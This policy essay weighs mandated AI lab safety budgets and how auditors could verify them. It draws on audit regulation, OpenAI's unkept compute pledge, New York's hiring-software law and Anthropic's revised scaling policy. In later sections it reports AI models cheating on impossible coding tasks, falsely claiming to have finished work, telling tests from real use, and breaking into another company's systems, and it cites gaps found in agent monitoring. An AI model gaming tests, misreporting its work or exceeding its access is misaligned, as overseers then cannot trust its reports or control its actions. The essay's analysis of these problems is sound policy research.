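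A committee's formal independence and meeting schedule therefore don't reveal much about it. What it asked for, and whether it ever refused to accept management's answer, would be more useful to know. A board committee overseeing a safety budget might ask why the safety team's chips arrived three months late and who used them in the meantime.

### The American audit regulator in 2026

The PCAOB still operates, but several of the checks around it are weakening. In November 2026 it approved a 2026–2030 plan and a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still has to approve. According to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026), the board will overhaul its inspections to find audit failures faster and focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm. Prickett (2026) reports in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement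 priorities and investigate misconduct* that the board has also created five specialist enforcement units.

Other changes reduce outside scrutiny. In June the board proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

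PCAOB inspectors have suddenly found far fewer serious faults at the four largest audit firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that the drop is due to chance. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. The PCAOB hasn't explained the drop, although it issued a press release about the previous year's results. If inspections have become easier to pass, DeFond and Lennox's findings suggest that auditors will eventually report fewer control weaknesses at their clients.

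In May 2026 the SEC also proposed requiring attestations only from companies that have had at least $2 billion of publicly held shares for two consecutive years (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). About 80.8% of public companies would be exempt, but they account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. The law professor Georgiev (2026), who opposes the proposal in its current form, calculates that about 1,600 companies, or 58% of those that now have an attestation, would no longer need one.

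Companies of any size would also be exempt from the attestation requirement until they had filed public reports for 60 months. Georgiev gives the example of GE Vernova, an energy business that separated from General Electric. It has $144 billion of publicly held shares and already obtains an attestation, but would no longer have to.

Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, as Mowshowitz notes. If the SEC adopts the proposal unchanged, a newly listed AI lab could go five years without an outside attestation of its financial controls. An auditor would still check its accounts, and management would still have to assess the controls. But financial statements would become a less reliable place for the compute disclosures that Dean and Larsen would eventually move there.

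### The auditors six AI companies have promised to hire

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an AI safety accord that broadly resembles Section 404. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House is considering whether to make it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

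The accord had no dates until the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has committed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls.
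- Also by 31 January, aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a lab could meet the commitment in full by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31.

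The auditors will also arrive a month before the companies need to have any minimum standards, so at first they may have nothing written to audit against. Those standards will be the company's own, whereas a Section 404 auditor uses a PCAOB audit standard and a definition of material weakness that the client didn't write.

The White House says the external auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That could mean reading the lab's test results once a year or running independent tests on every model before release. The requirement for internal controls is slightly more specific, since the controls should keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the commitments with deadlines requires an auditor to publish an opinion or provides for inspections of the auditors. Those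 inspections are the part of the Sarbanes-Oxley system with the best evidence behind it.

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002 and attestations didn't begin until 2004, so it would be unfair to expect a finished system within three months. The accord could develop the same way if the government fills in the missing parts, but so far the companies have promised very little that a court or regulator could enforce.

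Early results will be hard to interpret. If labs had material weaknesses as often as companies did in the first year of Section 404, there would be about a 36% chance that all six labs received clean opinions. But labs' safety controls are much newer than most companies' accounting controls, so weaknesses may be more common. If half of labs had a material weakness, the chance of six clean opinions from competent auditors would be less than 2%. Six clean opinions in the first year should therefore raise some doubts about the auditors.

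California has started with a legal duty to disclose and does not yet have much capacity to check what companies report. SB 53 gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. However, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Few people can do this work, and the labs want them too. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

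### Evaluators who work inside the lab

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed would have continuing access to a lab's staff and systems. They could watch staff classify a job, or hear that managers had moved the safety team's chips to a product launch. An annual auditor mostly sees records that the company has had time to prepare, and the FDA's Sunday visit to Ranbaxy showed that even a day can make a big difference to what an inspector finds.

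Embedding also creates risks that an annual visit doesn't. An evaluator who eats lunch with the researchers every day may come to see problems as they do, or hope to work for the lab. The lab could also limit what the evaluator sees without anyone outside knowing. The case of KPMG's lists shows the risk of staff moving between inspectors and the companies they inspect. It would help to require a waiting period before evaluators could work for the lab, and to give them the right to publish without its consent. A long waiting period, however, might deter some of the few people qualified to be evaluators.

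Outside evaluators can give an opinion that an accountant can't. Mowshowitz reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. This is more informative than a simple pass because METR judged the quality of the company's argument separately from the truth of its conclusion.

### What an auditor could sign about a safety budget

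Suppose the law sets a 25% floor and the example lab reports spending $2.55 billion of its $10 billion on safety. An auditor could attest that the lab paid the salaries and used the chips it reported, that the $10 billion total is complete, and that the lab applied the law's definition of safety consistently all year. The auditor could also test whether the lab's controls would catch a material error, as auditors do under Section 404.

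The law would have to define which errors count as material. Few investors would care about a $60 million error, which is only 2.4% of the reported safety spending, but correcting it would lower the figure to $2.49 billion, which is below the floor. The closer a lab's spending is to the floor, the smaller the errors its auditor has to find, and the evidence from India and China suggests that many labs would spend close to the floor.

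The auditor couldn't attest that $2.55 billion was enough, that the research was good or that the next model was safe. A Section 404 audit is limited in the same way, since a company with excellent financial controls can still go bankrupt because of a bad business plan. An auditor can check whether a payment was recorded correctly against an existing standard, but there is no agreed standard for how much safety work a given model needs.

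Auditors could verify some facts about the safety team's influence only in part. They could confirm that the lab had finished every test on a fixed list before releasing a model, or that the safety chief had signed the release. But embedded evaluators would be better placed than accountants to judge whether the list was the right one, since that is a technical question.

Most people who hear that a lab has passed a safety audit will assume that someone checked whether its models are dangerous. Auditors should therefore state at the top of the attestation that it covers spending, or newspapers will report that the auditors declared the lab safe.

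## What AI companies have done with earlier safety promises and rules

No law has yet required an AI lab to spend a fixed share of its resources on safety, but OpenAI once promised to do so. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of its compute to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the team it had set up to do this, and people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI had never provided the promised compute.

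### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. The company said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Almost every part of that promise turned out to be open to dispute.

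"Secured to date" suggests a fixed quantity, the chips OpenAI had bought or reserved by July 2023. If there were 100,000 of them, a fifth would be 20,000. If the company then tripled its chips every year, those 20,000 would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. Many readers probably expected more. A South China Morning Post headline described the project as taking up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which sounds like a share that grows with the company.

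It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the computing power over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article in Fortune (Kahn, 2024), reports that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips, 20% in each year would mean 20,000 chips running for four years, and 5% a year would mean only 5,000. If OpenAI could leave most of the computing power to the last year, nobody could call the promise broken before July 2027.

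OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the alignment problem rather than to the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many others to contribute, so it could have counted alignment work elsewhere in the company toward the pledge.

Kahn spoke to about six anonymous sources familiar with the team, who agreed that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but executives routinely turned this team down. The team published a paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

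Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments about chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

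In a 2026 New Yorker article quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that the team received only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. A researcher added that most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

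The 1% to 2% is a share of the company's compute, apparently its total at the time, while the pledge was 20% of what it had in July 2023. If the total tripled in the team's first year, 2% of it at the end of that year would equal 6% of the original amount, which is far below 20% but slightly more than 5% a year. OpenAI doesn't seem to have used this defence, and Murati's reported answer suggests that executives didn't think they were keeping the promise, however it was interpreted.

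OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in a public post, thanking him and saying safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI later disputed the researchers' belief that it had reserved better hardware for profitable work, but it doesn't deny the 1% to 2% figure in the passage Mowshowitz quotes.

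Most of the evidence comes from anonymous people, some of whom wanted the chips for themselves, and the two articles may share sources. But the accounts are consistent, Leike confirmed the general problem under his own name, and OpenAI could have resolved the question by publishing its usage figures.

A statute could close most of the gaps in the wording:

| What the pledge left open | What a statute could specify |
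|---|---|
| Whether 20% meant the chips of July 2023 or a growing total | A share of the compute the lab uses in the current period |
| How to spread the compute over four years | A minimum for every quarter, with no postponing |
| Whether other teams' work counted | A definition of qualifying work, and an official who controls the compute |
| Whether old chips counted as much as new ones | A common unit that allows for each chip's speed |
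| Who could refuse a request, and why | A written reason for each refusal, which an auditor can read |

A better-worded pledge would still not have shown whether 20% was a sensible amount. According to The New Yorker, the pledge might have been worth more than a billion dollars. For 25 people over four years, a billion dollars comes to $10 million of computing per person per year, though the team planned to automate much of its research, which takes a lot of chips. The refused requests show that the team could have used more than it got, but not that it could have used the full 20%.

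### Ethics staff who had to ask nicely

Sutskever's absence mattered so much because the team depended on a senior colleague's influence to get its chips. AI ethics staff at other technology companies have described the same dependence. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at firms with 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics.

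Colleagues were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but launching products came first. Ethics workers usually couldn't require a change or delay a release, so they looked for sympathetic managers, learned who had influence in each team and tried not to take up too much of the engineers' time. One ethics worker very rarely used words like "fairness" or "ethics" and offered instead to help make "a better product". Another left a job partly because he expected to have to call for a launch to be stopped, with no protection if he did.

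Reviewers had little time because product teams often asked for a review only after training the model, when a serious objection would delay the launch. Reviews at the design stage went much better. Some teams also lacked the money to replace a faulty dataset or the staff to test a model for fairness, and a mandated budget could pay for both.

The metrics problem would be harder to solve. Companies judged their teams on numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics staff had no comparable number to offer. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers given tools for measuring fairness asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer.

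Frequent reorganisations undid much of what persuasion had achieved. One intern had three bosses in three months. A spending floor would do little to prevent this, since a lab could keep its safety payroll constant while reassigning safety staff every quarter.

Ali and colleagues describe this as decoupling, but they reject the view that companies hire ethics staff only for show. Some recommendations did change products, depending on who was present. The sample probably isn't representative, because many of the more than 150 people invited declined, often citing confidentiality agreements. Ethics workers' accounts also don't show how often product managers had a good reason to refuse a recommendation. But Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that companies didn't carry out.

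### New York's law on hiring software

Companies have treated at least one binding rule on AI much as they treat voluntary promises. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses this software must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex, and must post a summary of the results online and notify candidates. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

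The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply with it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for these documents as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. In autumn 2023, the students found audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

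The figures can't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they do any of these things. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no visible audit might also use no such software, or might have hidden its audit on an obscure page of its website. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that outsiders can count the companies that comply but not the ones that don't. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

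Some employers seem to have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, so a lawyer might well advise a client to risk the fine.

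A longer search found more audits, but not many more employers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The audits were also weak tests of bias, because many lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Once Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants with missing data, tools that appeared to pass could often have been below the 0.8 threshold.

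The city did little to find out more. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department in charge. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones in the same material. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the department had checked only companies that had made some effort to comply.

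Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department said it had no evidence of widespread violations but, citing limited resources, refused to look for violations beyond the complaints it received or to find out why it received so few. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller found that it had that power and rarely used it.

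That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's targets and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. If the department pursues employers that have posted nothing, the law will get a fairer test than it had in its first two years.

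A safety budget law could avoid null compliance fairly easily by requiring every developer above a certain size to report a percentage, so that a missing report would itself be a violation. New York could have done something similar by requiring employers that used no covered tool to declare it. But each lab would still initially decide which of its projects counted as safety, giving it the kind of discretion New York's employers have over whether the law covers their tools.

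### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

As written, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter than a spending pledge. From September 2023, it tied safeguards to what a model could do. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed stronger protections against misuse and theft before going further. The company described this as a commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them.

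Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials ended after more powerful models had come out. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. One company might also be unable to provide the protections the policy would eventually require. On this point, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which said in a report that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

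Competition was behind much of this. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the AI policy institute GovAI, mentions another problem that Anthropic raised. Crossing a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one.

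The old promise also had an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic later widened it to cover any competitor that had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them.

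Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by labs worthless. Williams and Freund think the revised policy makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had never thought a pause was likely, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

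In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It sets the goals and grades its own progress, and the policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic could also have promised minimum staffing or investment for the goals, which would have been a small voluntary safety budget.

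A voluntary minimum would be just as easy to withdraw. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

### The commitments that held

Anthropic did keep an earlier part of the same policy. In May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, as a precaution for models that it was not yet sure had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 keeps those safeguards whatever competitors do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version, and by early 2026 a dozen companies had one.

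After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of its riskiest work.

Anthropic could not release a model without its safeguards, so its product teams also needed the safety work finished. OpenAI had just been publicly embarrassed. Neither company was trying to meet a percentage target. The 20% pledge had neither kind of pressure behind it, and executives could refuse a request for chips without delaying a product. However, Anthropic says its safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and it withdrew its promise to pause before keeping it became expensive.

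### Bad faith, vague wording and competition

The case for bad faith is strongest against OpenAI. Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool", and Murati's reported remark suggests that at least one senior executive never expected to deliver it. Neither remark proves that the company meant to break its word in July 2023. Executives may have believed in the pledge when they had spare chips and changed their minds when product teams wanted those chips. Some of New York's employers look worse, because they paid for audits and then withheld them even though they knew what the law required.

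Vague wording made it easier for companies to get away with all of this, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to. The phrase "secured to date" was ambiguous, but that isn't why OpenAI refused the team's requests. The ambiguity mattered later, when outsiders tried to establish whether the company had broken its promise.

Competition is the main explanation, including for the launch deadlines that the ethics workers repeatedly faced. Anthropic says it changed its policy partly because of competitors. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. Chief executives have an interest in believing this, but it is probably true.

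A mandate could fix most of the wording. It could also discourage bad faith if false figures carried a serious penalty and somebody checked the numbers, which New York hardly did. It would give safety staff more money but no say over a launch.

A mandated safety budget would relieve competitive pressure only among the labs it covered. Under a 25% floor, the example lab would cut its other research from $9.4 billion to $7.5 billion. If its American competitors had to meet the same floor, it would lose little ground to them. But its spending lead over a foreign lab that has no floor and spends $5 billion on such research would shrink from 88% to 50%, and its executives would have a reason to ask for exemptions.

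## Whether more safety spending lowers the risk from AI

If the example lab met a 25% floor honestly, it would spend another $1.9 billion a year on safety. Some of the money would go to safety research, whose results other labs can use if the lab publishes them. The rest would go to safety operations, which protect only the lab's own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one company's safety operations, which include keeping models under development in sealed-off environments, testing and monitoring the models its staff use, blocking misuse by customers, and responding to incidents.

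Labs have a commercial reason to underfund safety research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points to the research's upfront costs and to benefits that spill over to others. Suppose a new training method costs $50 million to develop and would save each of six labs $20 million in accident costs. The method would be worth $120 million to the industry, but a lab that paid for it alone would lose $30 million.

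A lab keeps more of the benefit from operations, since catching a faulty model early protects its own customers and reputation. Catastrophes are an exception because the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and it has little financial reason to prevent losses it couldn't pay for. A spending floor could therefore add the most in shared research and protection against disasters, but a lab free to choose how to spend the money would probably prefer operations that also improve its product.

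### Gan's model of safety compute

Gan's November 2026 model estimates how much extra safety research might reduce the risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. It covers one lab during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The period lasts 18 months at full speed. The lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

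The lab runs some risk for every month it uses a dangerous model, and a further risk whenever it trains a stronger one. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that scales down both:

danger this month = (risk from using the current model + risk from this month's capability gains) × e^(−S)

At the 5% share, safety knowledge, S, grows by about 0.086 a month. After eight months, the danger is half what it would have been without that knowledge. But the models are also becoming more dangerous, and the probability of catastrophe over the 18 months is 75%.

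Gan then lets a regulator move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period. If safety gets the same share of compute throughout, that share rises to about 15% and the probability of catastrophe falls to 58%. If the lab does more of the safety work early, the probability falls to 51%. The best schedule starts with more than a third of all compute going to safety and returns to 5% once the models are halfway to the end point.

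Knowledge gained early helps more because it reduces every later danger. In the baseline, AI speeds up research so much that the lab takes about 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish. Three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months, when it is too late to learn much.

This is in some tension with the AI Futures Project's plan to start a floor at 5% and raise it to around 25% as evidence comes in. The two are compatible if the increase happens before AI automates coding. A regulator still at 5% by then would be keeping the floor low when it should be high. However, Gan assumes the lab can multiply its safety compute about sevenfold overnight, and a real lab would waste much of it.

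### Taking the compute from customers or from research

Moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety reduces total danger 25% more than taking it from customers, because slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. The lab also uses each dangerous model for longer, which adds danger, but this effect is smaller in the baseline.

The drawback is that halving the share for capability research would postpone the end of the takeoff period by about four months. Customers would wait longer for the best models and for the chips that researchers would no longer need.

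How much customers lose from this depends on how many of those chips they could use. If they could use nearly all of them, Gan finds that taking safety compute from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research. If they could use no more than their present share, some should come from capability research too, and with constant shares the probability of catastrophe falls to 55% instead of 58%. The result changes at a customer share of about 64% after the takeoff period.

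That threshold depends on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute, it is the better source of extra safety compute, regardless of how much customers could use. Anthropic's filing for its share sale implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from research, not from customers who already can't get all they want. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so research's share could be below the threshold.

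At this modest budget, better timing lowers the probability by almost 7 percentage points, while allowing cuts to research lowers it by at most 3. If customers could lose three times as much, cutting research could lower the probability by nearly 8 points, even with the best timing.

### What the 75% and 51% depend on

Gan assumes that safety research works, so none of this is evidence that it does. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and guessed that strict regulation might reduce it to around 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Gan presents the results as consequences of those judgments, not as estimates. If the probability at full speed were 25%, the same approach would lower it to 14%.

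Gan also tested a fixed rule under other assumptions. Capability research keeps 50% of compute, and safety gets 14.5%.

| Assumption | Probability of catastrophe with 5% for safety | With 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
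| Knowledge loses some of its value as models improve | 87% | 77% |
| Safety research also advances capability | 75% | 59% |

If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, almost tripling its compute lowers the probability by about one percentage point. That understates the benefit because the probability is close to 100%, but total danger still falls by only 12%, compared with 37% in the baseline. Means-ends decoupling, in which an organization does the required work without achieving its purpose, can therefore occur even when the projects are good, if they achieve too little.

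Capability spillover makes little difference to the risk. Gan assumes that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute. Raising the safety share by 9.5 points therefore advances capability as much as adding about two points to a capability share that is already 50%. The same rate matters much more in the AI Futures Project's plan, which leaves only 5% of compute for capability research.

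Spillover matters more for how much safety a regulator can require. If safety work also brings better models sooner, customers lose less, so the regulator could require more safety for the same loss to customers. In Gan's tests, a regulator who didn't know about the spillover left the probability of catastrophe up to 6 percentage points higher than necessary.

### What $1.9 billion might buy

Gan assumes that half of the learning about safety happens without dedicated compute, for example through studying models in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Here is that formula applied to the example lab's money, only as an illustration, since the formula is about compute and nobody has measured the real returns.

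learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety spending ÷ $600 million)

| Yearly safety spending | Learning, compared with now | Gain per extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.6bn | 100% | |
| $1.0bn | 115% | 3.6 points |
| $1.5bn | 129% | 2.9 points |
| $2.0bn | 141% | 2.4 points |
| $2.5bn | 152% | 2.2 points |

The lab spends more than four times as much as under the old budget and learns about 50% more. The extra learning could still be worthwhile because knowledge accumulates. At Gan's baseline productivity, the danger would be 24% lower than under the old budget after six months and 55% lower after 18 months. With the weaker returns Gan also tries, the same spending would increase learning by only about 17%.

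Diminishing returns also make relabelling somewhat less damaging, because the relabelled dollars would have been the least productive. If the lab relabelled $570 million of the increase, as it would at the rate estimated for Chinese companies, it would still get about three quarters of the extra learning.

### More chips than people can use

A lab may run out of researchers to hire long before it runs out of chips to buy. If each safety researcher costs $1 million a year, the example lab's $200 million safety payroll pays for 200 people, and its $400 million of safety compute comes to $2 million per person. If the lab doubles the staff and spends the rest of its new budget on compute, each person has $5.25 million of it. If it can't hire anyone, each has $11.5 million. Someone training experimental models might welcome the extra compute, but someone who reads transcripts or looks for holes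 in a release plan has no use for it.

A fixed share of compute would soon make this worse. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. A safety share of that compute would also quadruple every year, faster than the supply of experienced safety researchers. Outsiders can't easily tell how a lab divides its money between people and chips. The research group Epoch AI broke down the expenses of three AI companies but couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs.

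If several labs had to hire at once, part of the money would go to higher salaries. Some of the new staff would come from universities, government institutes and the nonprofits that test the labs' models, so the hiring could leave fewer people to evaluate those models independently.

Labs could use much more compute for monitoring by having models check other models' work. The AI Futures Project also expects some research to need large amounts of compute, as the work of OpenAI's superalignment team evidently did.

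### When AI does the safety research

AI systems can use chips that people can't. IFP, an American think tank, describes an Anthropic project in which the company's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares AI agents with 28 researchers who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop one idea for reducing faults such as deception or sycophancy. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers'. The comparison was uneven because the agents could keep improving their methods against the tests, while the researchers got one attempt. But a lab with plenty of chips could give its own agents the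 same advantage.

Those faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents could tell whether a fix had worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the important work has no such benchmark. Nobody can safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm to see what it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then have to judge what the results mean for the real situation.

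People often make that judgement badly, and agents trained to win human approval will tend to make mistakes that humans don't notice. Agents with the same training may also have the same blind spots, so ten studies that agree could provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues cite two company tests of earlier models, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time.

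The argument is mostly conceptual, and human research has some of the same problems. Bowkis and colleagues point to the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Later experiments helped physicists abandon the idea, but a lab that wrongly concluded its model was safe might release it before anyone could correct the mistake.

As agents take over safety research, Bowkis and colleagues expect people to act like a funding body, judging results and deciding what to pay for next. A spending floor could make that job harder. The easiest way to use a lot of compute would be to assign thousands of agents to problems that already have benchmarks, which would produce impressive results for the annual report.

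### Measures short of catastrophe

A regulator that wanted evidence that the money was helping could count incidents, but the count would depend on how hard the lab looks. Suppose its models seriously misbehave 100 times in a year and the lab notices 20 cases. With a bigger budget, they misbehave 60 times and the lab notices 42. Misbehaviour has fallen by 40%, while reported incidents have more than doubled. To interpret the count, the regulator needs to know what share the lab catches. The lab could estimate this by planting examples of misbehaviour in its records and seeing how many its monitors find.

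The share of AI activity that a lab monitors would be useful too. TD Bank monitored 8% of its transactions, a figure that should have alarmed anyone who saw it. Anthropic has proposed publishing measures of how well it oversees its AI agents. But high coverage isn't enough if the monitors miss most problems or the most dangerous activity goes unmonitored. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the monitoring at one of the best-funded labs.

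Flaws found by outsiders are most informative when the lab also discloses which ones it already knew about. Suppose the lab's own testers have found 40 serious flaws, and outside testers find 20, 10 of which the lab already knew about. The lab had found half of the outsiders' flaws, so it may have found half of all flaws, which would make about 80 in total. The two groups have found 50 between them, which would leave about 30 unknown. The true number could be higher, because both groups probably look in the easy places first.

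Repair times are easier to interpret. If serious flaws used to stay open for 60 days and now stay open for 15, the lab has improved, unless it has started classifying the flaws that are slow to fix as minor.

Test results need to be read with more caution. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A better score after a year of higher spending might therefore mean only that the model has become better at taking tests.

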